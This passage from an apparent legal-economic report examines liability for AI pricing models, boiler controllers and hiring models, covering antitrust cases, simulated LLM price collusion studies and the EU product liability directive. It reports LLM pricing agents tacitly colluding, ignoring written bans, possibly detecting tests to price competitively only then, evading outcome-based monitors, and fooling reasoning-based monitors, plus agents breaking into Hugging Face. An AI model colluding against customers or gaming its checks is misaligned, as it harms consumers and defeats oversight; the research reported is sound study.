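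The guests had no direct evidence of an agreement between the hotels, such as an email. American courts let plaintiffs infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but only with additional evidence, because competitors may charge similar prices for independent reasons. The guests pointed to the exchange of data and to the hotels' behaviour when demand weakened. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy allegedly fell by 8 per cent while room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. A casino-hotel has a strong reason to fill its rooms because guests also gamble, and the Third Circuit wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for leaving them empty.

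This part of the reasoning would be weaker against a group of hotels without casinos. An ordinary hotel can sometimes earn more by selling fewer rooms at higher rates, so rising rates and falling occupancy would be less suspicious.

The court also considered how much outsiders must know about an opaque system before they can sue. The trial judge had wanted the guests to explain in more detail how the software combined the hotels' data. The Third Circuit replied that they couldn't be expected to explain proprietary software before they could demand evidence from its owner. Opacity therefore didn't protect the hotels at this early stage. The guests must still prove their allegations, and the court stressed that it hadn't decided how the software works.

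The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would be conspiring if they all used the same pricing formula in a spreadsheet. The court thought the guests had alleged much more than this, because they claimed that the software pooled confidential data and that each hotel could expect the others to follow the software's recommendations. Although the two rulings had different results, in both circuits buying the same software as a competitor is not enough to break the law.

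California has made such cases easier to bring. Under a state law known as AB 325, in force since January 2026, a plaintiff suing under California's competition law must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law also covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends. It does not make a firm liable for high prices alone.

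Federal enforcement has also focused on data. The Justice Department settled a case against RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, over its use of competitors' non-public information. In September 2026, the department advised firms to know what data go into their pricing tools.

### Can pricing models collude without an agreement?

All of these rules leave a gap if models can keep prices high without any contact between the firms. Researchers have tested this in simulated markets. In hotel terms, imagine two similar hotels competing for 100 possible guests a night, where each occupied room costs a hotel €100. A guest can choose either hotel or neither. If p₁ and p₂ are the hotels' rates in hundreds of euros, the first hotel sells this many rooms:

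q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

| Room rates | First hotel's nightly profit | Second hotel's nightly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge about €147 | €2,230 | €2,230 |
| Both charge €192.50 | €3,375 | €3,375 |
| First charges €160, second charges €192.50 | €4,069 | €1,710 |

At about €147, neither hotel can gain by changing its rate alone. Economists call this the Nash equilibrium and use it as the competitive benchmark. A single owner of both hotels would charge €192.50. If both hotels charge that much, the first can earn an extra €694 for one night by cutting its rate to €160. But if the second then returns to the competitive rate, each hotel earns €1,145 a night less than before, so one night of retaliation more than cancels the gain. Two models that learn to predict retaliation could keep rates high without communicating.

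*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 in a market of the same form. Each firm had its own copy of the model, which received past prices and its own sales and profits but could not communicate with the other copy. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds and never told it to collude. Prices rose above the competitive level and sometimes above the monopoly level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes this design and partly replicates it.

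Small changes in the model's instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were higher when Fish and colleagues told the model to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and lower when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers also rewound some simulations, added a concern about price wars to the model's written plans, and reran the simulations from there. Prices rose, which suggests that an expectation of retaliation helped keep them high.

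The effect was weaker in Garra's replication with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first instruction, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the second instruction, average prices were slightly below the competitive level.

These simulations pair identical models, but real competitors often differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, mostly using a DeepSeek model.

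| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that plan for the long run | 22% |
| One that plans for the long run, one that maximises immediate profit | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data on competitors' prices | 7% |
| Two with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three that plan for the long run | 36% |
| Four that plan for the long run | 11% |
| Five that plan for the long run | 3% |

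This suggests that collusion is unlikely in a city with many independent hotels and different pricing systems, and more likely in a small resort where three hotels use the same system. But differences between sellers may not continue to protect competition. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, two sellers that both planned for the long run charged 57 per cent above the competitive level. Prices were still 36 per cent above it when the sellers' planning horizons differed, and 42 per cent when their access to data differed. They ran each of these tests only five times, but the results are a reason not to rely on differences between models to keep prices competitive.

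### Written bans and penalties

The easiest precaution for a hotel group is to tell its model not to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026) tests this instruction in the same kind of market. A small DeepSeek model charged about 13 per cent above the competitive price by default, and about 29 per cent above it when told to avoid collusion.

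They describe this as collusion that persists despite instructions, but the small model may have become worse at pricing rather than better at colluding. Customers would pay more under either explanation. The firms captured 44 per cent of the available monopoly gain (the difference between competitive and monopoly profit) without the instruction and only 19 per cent with it, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When Riemer and colleagues gave the same instruction to GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, its prices fell to the competitive level.

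| Model | Price relative to the competitive level, without a written ban or warning | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek model (Riemer and colleagues) | 13% above | 29% above |
| GPT-5.4 (Riemer and colleagues) | 5% above | Equal |
| GPT-5-mini (Keppo and colleagues) | 57% above | 29% below |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (Garra) | 17% above | 7% above |

Garra used a warning that somebody was monitoring the market rather than a ban. A ban led GPT-5-mini to cut its prices almost to cost, which a hotel could not sustain for long.

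*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from a written ban in a different market. Two firms chose how much of two products to make, and could collude by each taking over one product. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, and the researchers ran each set of rules 90 times. They counted collusion as severe if production became far more specialised or concentrated than expected under competition. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules and 44.4 per cent with a written ban, a difference that could be due to chance. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the average level of collusion rose under the ban.

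Penalties worked much better. In a third set of runs, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, and could also suspend a firm. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs. The program did not have to prove an agreement or interpret a model's reasoning, so this is fairly direct evidence that penalties based on outcomes can change what opaque models do.

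Enforcement would be harder in practice than it was in the experiment. The program checked the market every round and punished firms quickly, imposing the first sanction at about round five on average. It also looked for concentration and specialisation, which the researchers used to measure success. The models may therefore have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered sanctions rather than to compete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might exploit fixed thresholds in this way.

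The size of the penalty seems to matter a great deal. Riemer and colleagues gave another copy of the small DeepSeek model the power to fine the two firms, but instructed it to fine them as little as possible. The fines took about 4 per cent of profits and hardly changed prices. Garra tested a penalty that, like damages, grew with the accumulated overcharge. It reduced prices from 17 per cent to about 2 per cent above the competitive level, though with only seven runs for each condition. Garra based the penalty on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't affect the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

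Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for deterrence as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability of a sanction, S is its cost to the firm and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. Suppose each of the group's forty hotels has 100 rooms and fills 70 per cent of them, so the group sells about 1,022,000 room-nights a year. Overcharging by €40 a night would bring in about €41 million a year, less the profit lost from guests who stayed away. At €220 a night, the group's turnover from rooms would be about €225 million, so the maximum EU fine would be about €22.5 million. The fine alone might not remove one year's gain, even if the Commission were certain to impose it.

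Compensation would have to provide the rest of the deterrent. EU law entitles guests to recover only their losses from an infringement, and few people would sue over €40. Successful plaintiffs in American federal cases receive three times their loss, which matches Shavell's multiplier if firms pay for one overcharge in three. But under both systems, guests must first prove an infringement, so they would recover nothing if the models kept prices high without an agreement or an abuse.

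### High prices with innocent causes

The main objection to making firms liable whenever their pricing models keep prices above the competitive level is that nobody can reliably observe that level in a real market. Researchers know the competitive price in their simulations because they wrote the demand formula. A hotel room in a real city might cost €220 because of collusion, a trade fair, higher wages or a shortage of hotels. Riemer and colleagues warn that enforcement based on effects alone could therefore penalise lawful conduct or fail to act against collusion.

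Suppose an authority screens 1,000 local hotel markets, and pricing models are colluding in 50 of them. It flags any market where room rates are well above what it would expect from costs and demand.

| Test | Colluding markets flagged | Innocent markets flagged | Share of flagged markets that are colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold: catches 80% of collusion, flags 10% of innocent markets | 40 | 95 | 30% |
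| Strict threshold: catches 50% of collusion, flags 2% of innocent markets | 25 | 19 | 57% |

Most penalties would fall on innocent hotels under the lenient threshold. The strict one would miss half of the colluding markets, and more than two-fifths of its penalties would still be mistakes. Such errors would weaken the incentive to oversee the model. A hotel group that might be penalized whether or not its model colludes gains less from checking it, and may instead keep rates low during trade fairs, when high rates help ration scarce rooms. The test would be more useful for choosing which markets to investigate than for imposing penalties.

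An investigator would not solve the problem by looking for evidence of collusion in the intermediate steps that some models write out before answering. Riemer and colleagues altered the internal activity of the small DeepSeek model to make its prices more or less collusive. Prices ranged from almost competitive to about 20 per cent above that level, but the probability of collusion that a second model estimated from the written reasoning stayed between 32 and 34 per cent. A panel of seven different models did no better at detecting the change.

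There is also a dispute about whether tacit coordination should be unlawful at all. Human managers may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and decide not to start a price war, so a stricter rule for software could seem arbitrary. Riemer and colleagues respond that the law allows this behaviour because people find it hard to sustain, and that AI removes this difficulty. That is a good reason to reconsider the rule, but a court would still need to tell the hotel what to do differently, and it could hardly order the hotel to ignore competitors' public rates.

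### Testing how a model behaves

Behavioural tests could avoid some of these problems. An investigator can put the model in a simulated market with a known competitive price and see what it charges. Unlike with a human manager, the investigator can also rewind the simulation, change one thing and run it again, as Fish and colleagues did when they added the concern about price wars. In a real dispute, an authority could replay a hotel's booking data with a competitor's rate lowered and see how the model responds, provided the hotel or the model's developer had kept the version in use at the time.

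Riemer and colleagues go further and argue that AI agents should need a certificate before they make decisions that affect markets. They propose that testers keep the tests secret and update them often, so that developers can't train models to pass. The tests would measure prices and profits instead of the model's explanations, and would set the model against both competitive and collusive opponents. To pass, a model would have to charge close to the competitive price. Low profits would not be enough, because a firm can overcharge its customers and still earn little, as the small DeepSeek model did. Any later change to the model or its instructions would void the certificate.

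A certificate would be most useful if it put pressure on the developer, which can correct the model for all its customers. It would also give the hotel group a way to avoid liability, which a penalty for high prices alone would not. But certification works only if the tests resemble the market. Keppo and colleagues found that the number of competitors, their planning horizons and their data could matter more than the size of the model. A model that behaves well against four simulated competitors may not do so in a resort with two other hotels. If every new instruction from a revenue manager voided the certificate, the group would have to keep retesting the model or stop adjusting it.

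The model might also detect the test and price competitively only while it lasts. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions during official tests. They suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test, but a hotel group seldom has the access this requires. Regulators could reduce the problem by combining tests before use with checks on real prices afterwards.

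They also suggest that the law should presume that a firm using such agents intends to collude, and require it to prove otherwise with behavioural tests. This presumption would be hard to justify for every market, given how quickly prices fell in simulations with four or five sellers. It would make more sense in concentrated markets where most competitors use the same pricing system.

### What the hotel group could do about its room rates

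The hotel group should first find out what data the developer puts into the pricing model, as the Justice Department advises. The contract should prohibit the developer from using competitors' confidential rates or occupancy to set the group's prices, and from giving the group's own data to competitors. The group should also ask for a description of each data source and notice of any change, and find out which nearby hotels use the same system. These inexpensive precautions would make a claim like the one in Atlantic City much harder to bring.

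The group should also keep real control over its prices. The Third Circuit observed that a claim may well fail if hotels routinely depart from the software's recommendations. Token changes, such as altering every tenth rate by a euro, would create a record of independence without helping guests. It would be better to alert the revenue manager automatically when a hotel's rates have risen for several weeks while its occupancy has fallen. The manager can then look for an ordinary cause, such as higher costs or a large cancellation, and reduce the rate if there isn't one.

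Testing the model in a simulated market is also affordable, since Garra's full set of experiments cost roughly $100 in model usage fees. The hotel group could run two copies of its pricing model against each other for 300 simulated nights and compare their rates with the known competitive rate. It could then replace one copy with a simple program that always undercuts the other, and repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model or a manager changes its instructions. The group should also test an instruction to price independently, and use it if it lowers the simulated rates. It shouldn't assume the instruction will work, because the experiments with written bans gave such different results.

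A test in real hotels would be more informative but harder to interpret. The group could choose ten hotels at random and hide competitors' rates from the model for a season. If rates at those hotels fell compared with the other thirty, the model might have been using competitors' rates to avoid competing. But competitors' rates also reflect demand. Without them, the model may charge too little during a trade fair because it doesn't detect the extra demand, even if it had not been avoiding competition. The group should therefore compare nights with similar demand.

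If the tests suggest that the model is keeping rates too high, the group could set it to give more weight to filling rooms, stop it from reacting to every change in a competitor's rate, or switch to a different system. Each of these could reduce the group's profit, whereas checking the data costs almost nothing. Guests ordinarily have no claim if the model has learned by itself to keep rooms at €220, so a group that cares only about its expected legal costs will probably check the data and leave the rates alone.

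## When does product liability reach the deployer?

Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for certain kinds of harm it causes, even if the maker took every care. Unlike a guest who overpays because of a pricing model, a guest injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove an agreement or an abuse to be compensated. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive expressly applies product liability to AI. But the directive covers firms that make or supply a product, so a hotel group that only uses one will usually fall outside it.

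### What the new directive covers

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that enter the market, or that a firm first puts into service, after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this starting date by a day in May 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

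The European Union's new directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals that explain its articles. According to these recitals, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is outside the directive unless somebody supplies it commercially.

A hotel group that licensed its model in 2025 could still come under the new rules. If an update or the model's continued learning changes it substantially, the law treats it as a new product from the date of the change.

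When a court decides whether a product is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, it must consider how the product might change as it learns and how connected products might affect it. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so an unsafe boiler controller would still be defective even if its manual warned that the water may occasionally reach 70 °C. Under the recital that matters most for opaque models, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

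Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive largely removes this defence for software the manufacturer still controls, which includes any software it can still update. The manufacturer is therefore liable for a faulty update and for failing to supply one needed for safety. If the hotel group receives a safety update but doesn't install it, the developer isn't liable for the missing update.

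### The scalded guest's claim

Suppose the hotel group licenses a new boiler model in the spring of 2027, and that summer the model sends water at 70 °C to a shower and burns a guest. The guest sues the developer. She has to prove that the model was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

The claimant begins with very little evidence, since the developer holds the test results and version records. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile the evidence into a form she can understand. The court can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose what it must, the court presumes that the model was defective.

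The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes, which is the example in the recitals. A shower that suddenly reaches 70 °C may be a similar case, although the developer could reply that hot-water tanks are often kept this hot to kill legionella, and that the hotel should have fitted a mixing valve. The court presumes a defect as well if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. These rules may include parts of the AI Act.

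If neither presumption applies, the guest can argue that technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove. She then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her burn, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty and add that a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

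These rules help the scalded guest more than a guest with Legionnaires' disease. In the earlier example, the probability that the hotel's water caused any one case was 40 per cent. The directive does not define "likely". If courts take it to mean "more likely than not", the sick guest will still lose.

Compensation covers the burnt guest's medical costs and lost income, as well as her pain if national law allows it. Neither a contract nor a national law can cap the amount. If the water also ruined her property, she can claim for her phone, but not for a laptop she used only for work.

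The developer also has the development risk defence. It isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible, so it can't rely on its own ignorance. The model's opacity should not be enough either, because a simulated cold snap would reveal that the model overheats water even if nobody can explain why. The defence is more likely to succeed if the fault appears only in a combination of conditions that no known test would have found. The period for judging what was discoverable can last as long as the developer controls the model, so a new testing method might end the defence for a model already in use. This gives developers a reason to keep testing.

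The hotel could end up paying even though the guest sued the developer. If the model was defective and the hotel also carelessly left out a mixing valve, the developer must still compensate her in full. The developer can then try to recover part of the money from the hotel under national law or their contract. The guest may want the hotel's temperature log, but the directive's duty to disclose falls on the defendant. If she sues only the developer, whether the hotel has to produce the log depends on national procedural law.

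### How far national laws have got

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky, but on 4 December Austria still had only a ministry draft.

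The delay could matter to an injured guest, because a directive binds governments, and a person ordinarily can't enforce it directly against a private company. In a country without the new law, her claim would depend on how broadly the courts were willing to interpret the old one.

The national laws will also differ, although the directive leaves countries little freedom. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have proposed easing the burden of proof even when the difficulty of proving a claim is less than "excessive". The directive does not clearly permit this, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

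### When a user becomes a manufacturer

The directive makes manufacturers liable first. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases a firm that stores and ships the product. Distributors are liable only if they fail to identify someone higher up the supply chain within a month. The directive does not list deployers, so the hotel group is liable under it only if it also fills one of these roles.

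| What the hotel group does | Is it a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Runs the boiler model as supplied | No |
| Adjusts settings within the range the developer planned for | Almost certainly not |
| Adds a mixing valve or an alarm | Probably not |
| Sells the model to other hotels under its own brand | Yes |
| Builds its own boiler controller | Yes |
| Connects a model meant only for pricing to the boilers | Probably |
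| Retrains the boiler model without the developer's consent | Possibly |

A company that sells a product under its own brand counts as its manufacturer because it presents itself as the maker. ActuIA points out that this applies to a company that sells an AI agent under its own name.

Januschewsky thinks that a firm doesn't become a manufacturer by using AI internally. That seems right for a tool the firm bought, but the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If the group built a boiler controller around a free model from a non-commercial project, the group could be the only manufacturer an injured guest can sue.

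The rule on modifications is harder to apply. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

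Because of the second condition, most simple safety measures don't count as substantial modifications. A mixing valve lowers the temperature at the shower and leaves the tank hot, so it reduces the risk of scalds without obviously increasing another risk. Forcing the model to keep the whole tank at 45 °C also prevents scalds, but it lets legionella grow. If the developer didn't foresee that setting in its risk assessment, the change might be a substantial modification, even though the group made it to protect its guests.

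A firm that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This defence works well for a boiler with a new pump, but it will seldom work for a retrained opaque model. Retraining can change the model's behaviour in situations the firm never considered, and nobody can reliably separate the parts it affected from the parts it did not.

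The group is best protected if the developer consents to the modification. The directive treats a modification that the manufacturer authorises as within the manufacturer's control, so the developer remains responsible for it. A cautious developer may refuse consent for that reason.

A guest's lawyer might also argue that the group manufactures hot water. The directive's recitals list water as a product, and they include some products that a firm makes to provide a service. But the directive does not cover services as such, and a hotel stay is mainly a service, so this argument seems unlikely to succeed.

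### Harm that the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they didn't use for work. Injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health. Under the recitals, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

An applicant whom the model wrongly ranks last therefore has no product liability claim for her lost wages, even if she can prove that she would have got the job with a correct ranking. If she were then diagnosed with depression, she might argue that she had suffered an injury, but she would still have to show that the model was unsafe rather than merely inaccurate or unfair. She will usually have a better claim under equality law. The guest who pays €220 for a room that should cost €180 has no product liability claim either, because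 he has lost only money.

Businesses can't claim either, because the directive compensates only natural persons. If the group's model corrupted a supplier's order system, the supplier would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

### What an ordinary deployer answers for

The directive leaves other national claims intact, and these are the claims that usually reach a deployer. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* that the EU has no general liability regime for AI. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?* describes national courts dividing responsibility between designers and users case by case.

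The burnt guest could sue the hotel for negligence, the most general of these claims. She also has a contract with the hotel, and a claim under it may be easier to win. In German law, for example, once she proves that the hotel breached its duty to protect her, the hotel must show that it wasn't at fault. Contract law is less help to job applicants who were never hired, because any duties the hotel owes them before a contract exists are narrower.

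An employer is also liable for its staff's carelessness. If an engineer turns off the temperature alarm and a guest is burnt, the group pays, even if its directors knew nothing about it. But a model isn't an employee, so this rule depends on finding a careless person. If everyone at the hotel behaved reasonably and the model overheated the water anyway, the guest may have no claim against the hotel, unless the law gives the hotel a duty it cannot delegate.

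The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI, including deployers, from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, a labour federation and a technology policy group supported the bill, and the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

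The law does not impose strict liability, so a guest scalded in a San Diego hotel must still prove that the hotel failed to take ordinary care. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that the defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. The hotel can't argue that "the model did it", but it can argue that no reasonable hotel would have expected the model to behave that way. When the model is opaque, these two arguments can be nearly the same. The law probably does more to rule out bad excuses than to get hotels that are already careful to take more care.

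### How American product liability moved back towards negligence

American product liability once looked stricter than it does now. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California held that the maker of a power tool was liable for injuries caused by a defect, even without proof of carelessness. Two years later the American Law Institute, a group of lawyers that writes influential summaries of the law, recommended a similar rule nationwide. Under that rule, many courts asked whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

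This test was easiest to apply to a product that left the factory in the wrong condition, such as a cracked bottle. Consumers' expectations of a complicated design were harder to determine, because any car could be safer if it were heavier or slower. In 1978 the same California court added a second test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and required the manufacturer to prove otherwise. The American Law Institute went further in its 1998 summary of the law, which defined a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Some states still use the consumer expectations test, at least for some products.

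The newer test requires almost the same comparison as negligence. Suppose a safer boiler controller would prevent €80,000 of expected harm a year. If the safer design costs €50,000, the existing one is defective and the developer pays for the injuries. If it costs €100,000, the existing design is not defective and the guests bear the €80,000. The developer therefore has a reason to adopt the safer design when it would prevent more harm than it costs. But the remaining harm gives the developer no reason to sell fewer controllers, so the test lacks the effect on activity levels that Shavell saw in strict liability.

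A burnt guest might not have to propose a redesign of the opaque model, because the safer design can be a separate part. An ordinary limiter that shuts off any water above 50 °C would be cheap and easy to explain to a jury. A hiring model has no safeguard this simple, and American product liability generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss.

American courts have also disagreed about when software counts as a product. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that the developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks this could still lead companies to test more, as negligence law has done in computer security.

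Strict liability is even less likely to apply to a deployer, because product liability in the United States applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. A hotel that only uses a boiler model would instead face a negligence claim. Anat Lior argues that leading AI developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that the firms hosting and deploying their models may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

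### The proposals to make operators liable

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law that would have applied directly to the hotel group. It would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, even if they had taken due care or the AI had acted autonomously, and required them to carry insurance. An operator was anyone who had some control over the system's risks and benefited from running it, and could be a deployer or a developer. For other AI, an operator would have been liable unless it could prove, for instance, that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it up to date.

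The second part of this plan is perhaps more interesting for oversight than the first, because it would have given the operator of an ordinary model a direct reason to monitor it, although a court might have accepted extensive paperwork as proof of monitoring. The strict part was weakened by Parliament's proposal to cap compensation at €2 million for deaths and injuries from one operation of a system. In the earlier example, a legionella outbreak caused €10 million of harm, and a hotel company with only €2 million to lose would not buy monitoring that was worth its cost. The cap would have given even the richest hotel group the same incentive as that company.

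The Commission chose a milder approach. On 28 September 2022, it proposed new rules for products and for AI, as Wery (2022) reported in *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l’IA*. The product rules became Directive 2024/2853. The proposed AI Liability Directive kept fault as the basis of liability but would have made fault claims easier to win. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved a relevant fault and it was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the two.

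This could have helped the rejected applicant, since the proposal was not limited to physical harm. If the hotel group had failed to monitor its hiring model as the instructions required, she would still have had to prove that failure and show that she was denied the job because of the ranking. But the court could have presumed that the failure had affected the ranking. This would have given the group a stronger reason to monitor the model, though it would not have been liable for errors that happened despite proper monitoring.

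The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally withdrew it that October, according to Touati and colleagues. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

The dispute returned to Parliament in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and asked for a law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet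 in force. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right, also sees gaps in the law, so the split does not follow party lines exactly.

From 9 December, EU law will treat an AI product that injures someone much like a phone charger, which makes Van Sparrentak's comparison less persuasive. The Hugging Face case is better evidence of a gap in liability. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company. The directive also excludes systems that a developer is still testing and has not put on the market or into service. Kokalari's opposing argument is less convincing because the AI Act works mainly through duties and fines rather than by compensating victims.

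*Law Proofing the Future* opposes any special law for AI, arguing that legislators know too little about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, that large companies tend to shape such rules in their own favour, and that ordinary tort law can adapt case by case. This is a reasonable argument against a long list of technical duties, but a weaker one against a short rule about who must prove what, which would leave the rest of tort law unchanged. Another objection, to strict liability for every operator, is practical: a small hotel may be unable to correct a fault in a model it licenses.

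### What incentive is left for the hotel group

For the hot-water plant, the directive gives the developer a strong reason to make the model safe but gives the group a much weaker reason to check it. A similar rule in De Chiara, Manna and Singh's model makes the developer pay, and the deployer stops sending an engineer. The group still faces negligence and contract claims, and the developer may try to recover money from the group after a scald. If these claims succeed only when the group was careless, the result is closer to conditional liability, under which a check protects the deployer even if it achieves little. For hiring and room rates, the directive adds no incentive for either firm.

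The rule on modifications can also discourage a useful improvement. Suppose the boiler model causes €50,000 of expected harm a year, and the group normally ends up paying a fifth of the harm while the developer pays the rest. The group could retrain the model on data from its own plumbing for €10,000 a year and reduce the expected harm to €20,000. But the retrained model sometimes lets the tank cool at night, and this new legionella hazard makes the change a substantial modification.

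| Choice | Group's yearly cost | Developer's yearly cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | €10,000 | €40,000 | €50,000 |
| Retrain without consent and become liable as the manufacturer | €30,000 | €0 | €30,000 |
| Retrain with the developer's consent | €14,000 | €16,000 | €30,000 |

Retraining saves €20,000 overall but triples the group's cost if it acts alone, so the group leaves the model as it is. With the developer's consent, the group would still lose €4,000 a year, but the developer would save €24,000 and could easily pay for the retraining. A developer and a large hotel chain might agree to this. A developer with thousands of small customers is more likely to forbid all retraining, because it would otherwise be liable for versions it had never tested.

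This deterrent is sometimes useful. A hotel engineer who retrains a boiler model without knowing how to test it may well make it more dangerous, and the directive gives the group a reason to leave retraining to the developer. It also makes external limits, such as valves and alarms, more attractive than changes to the model, and such limits are probably the right choice for hot water anyway.

Monitoring a model can expose a deployer to liability for negligence, though it doesn't turn the deployer into a manufacturer, because monitoring doesn't modify the model. Suppose the hotel group's temperature logs show that three hotels need new valves, at €15,000 in total, and the group doesn't buy them. A guest later burnt at one of these hotels has an easy case, since the group knew about the danger. A manager with no budget for repairs may therefore prefer not to monitor. Courts can reduce this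 incentive by treating a failure to monitor as careless too. This is easier to do for a thermometer, which any hotel can be expected to read, than for a hiring model whose errors appear only after deliberate testing.

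## What does the EU AI Act require of deployers, and how is it enforced?

The EU AI Act sets duties for firms that build or use AI, and authorities can fine a firm that neglects them. The Act does not make anyone pay for the harm an AI system causes. The hotel group could therefore break the Act without harming anyone, for example by deleting its hiring model's logs after a month. It could also comply fully and still reject good applicants because the model ranked them too low.

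### Which of the group's uses are high-risk?

Most of a deployer's duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk.

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring but not room pricing. A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal data is almost certainly profiling.

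The hot-water plant is harder to classify. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need an outside assessment, which can include gas boilers and pressure equipment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system that only improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. A failure of the boiler model could scald guests, so the model is probably a safety component, and whether it is high-risk then depends on the kind of boiler.

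### What a deployer must do

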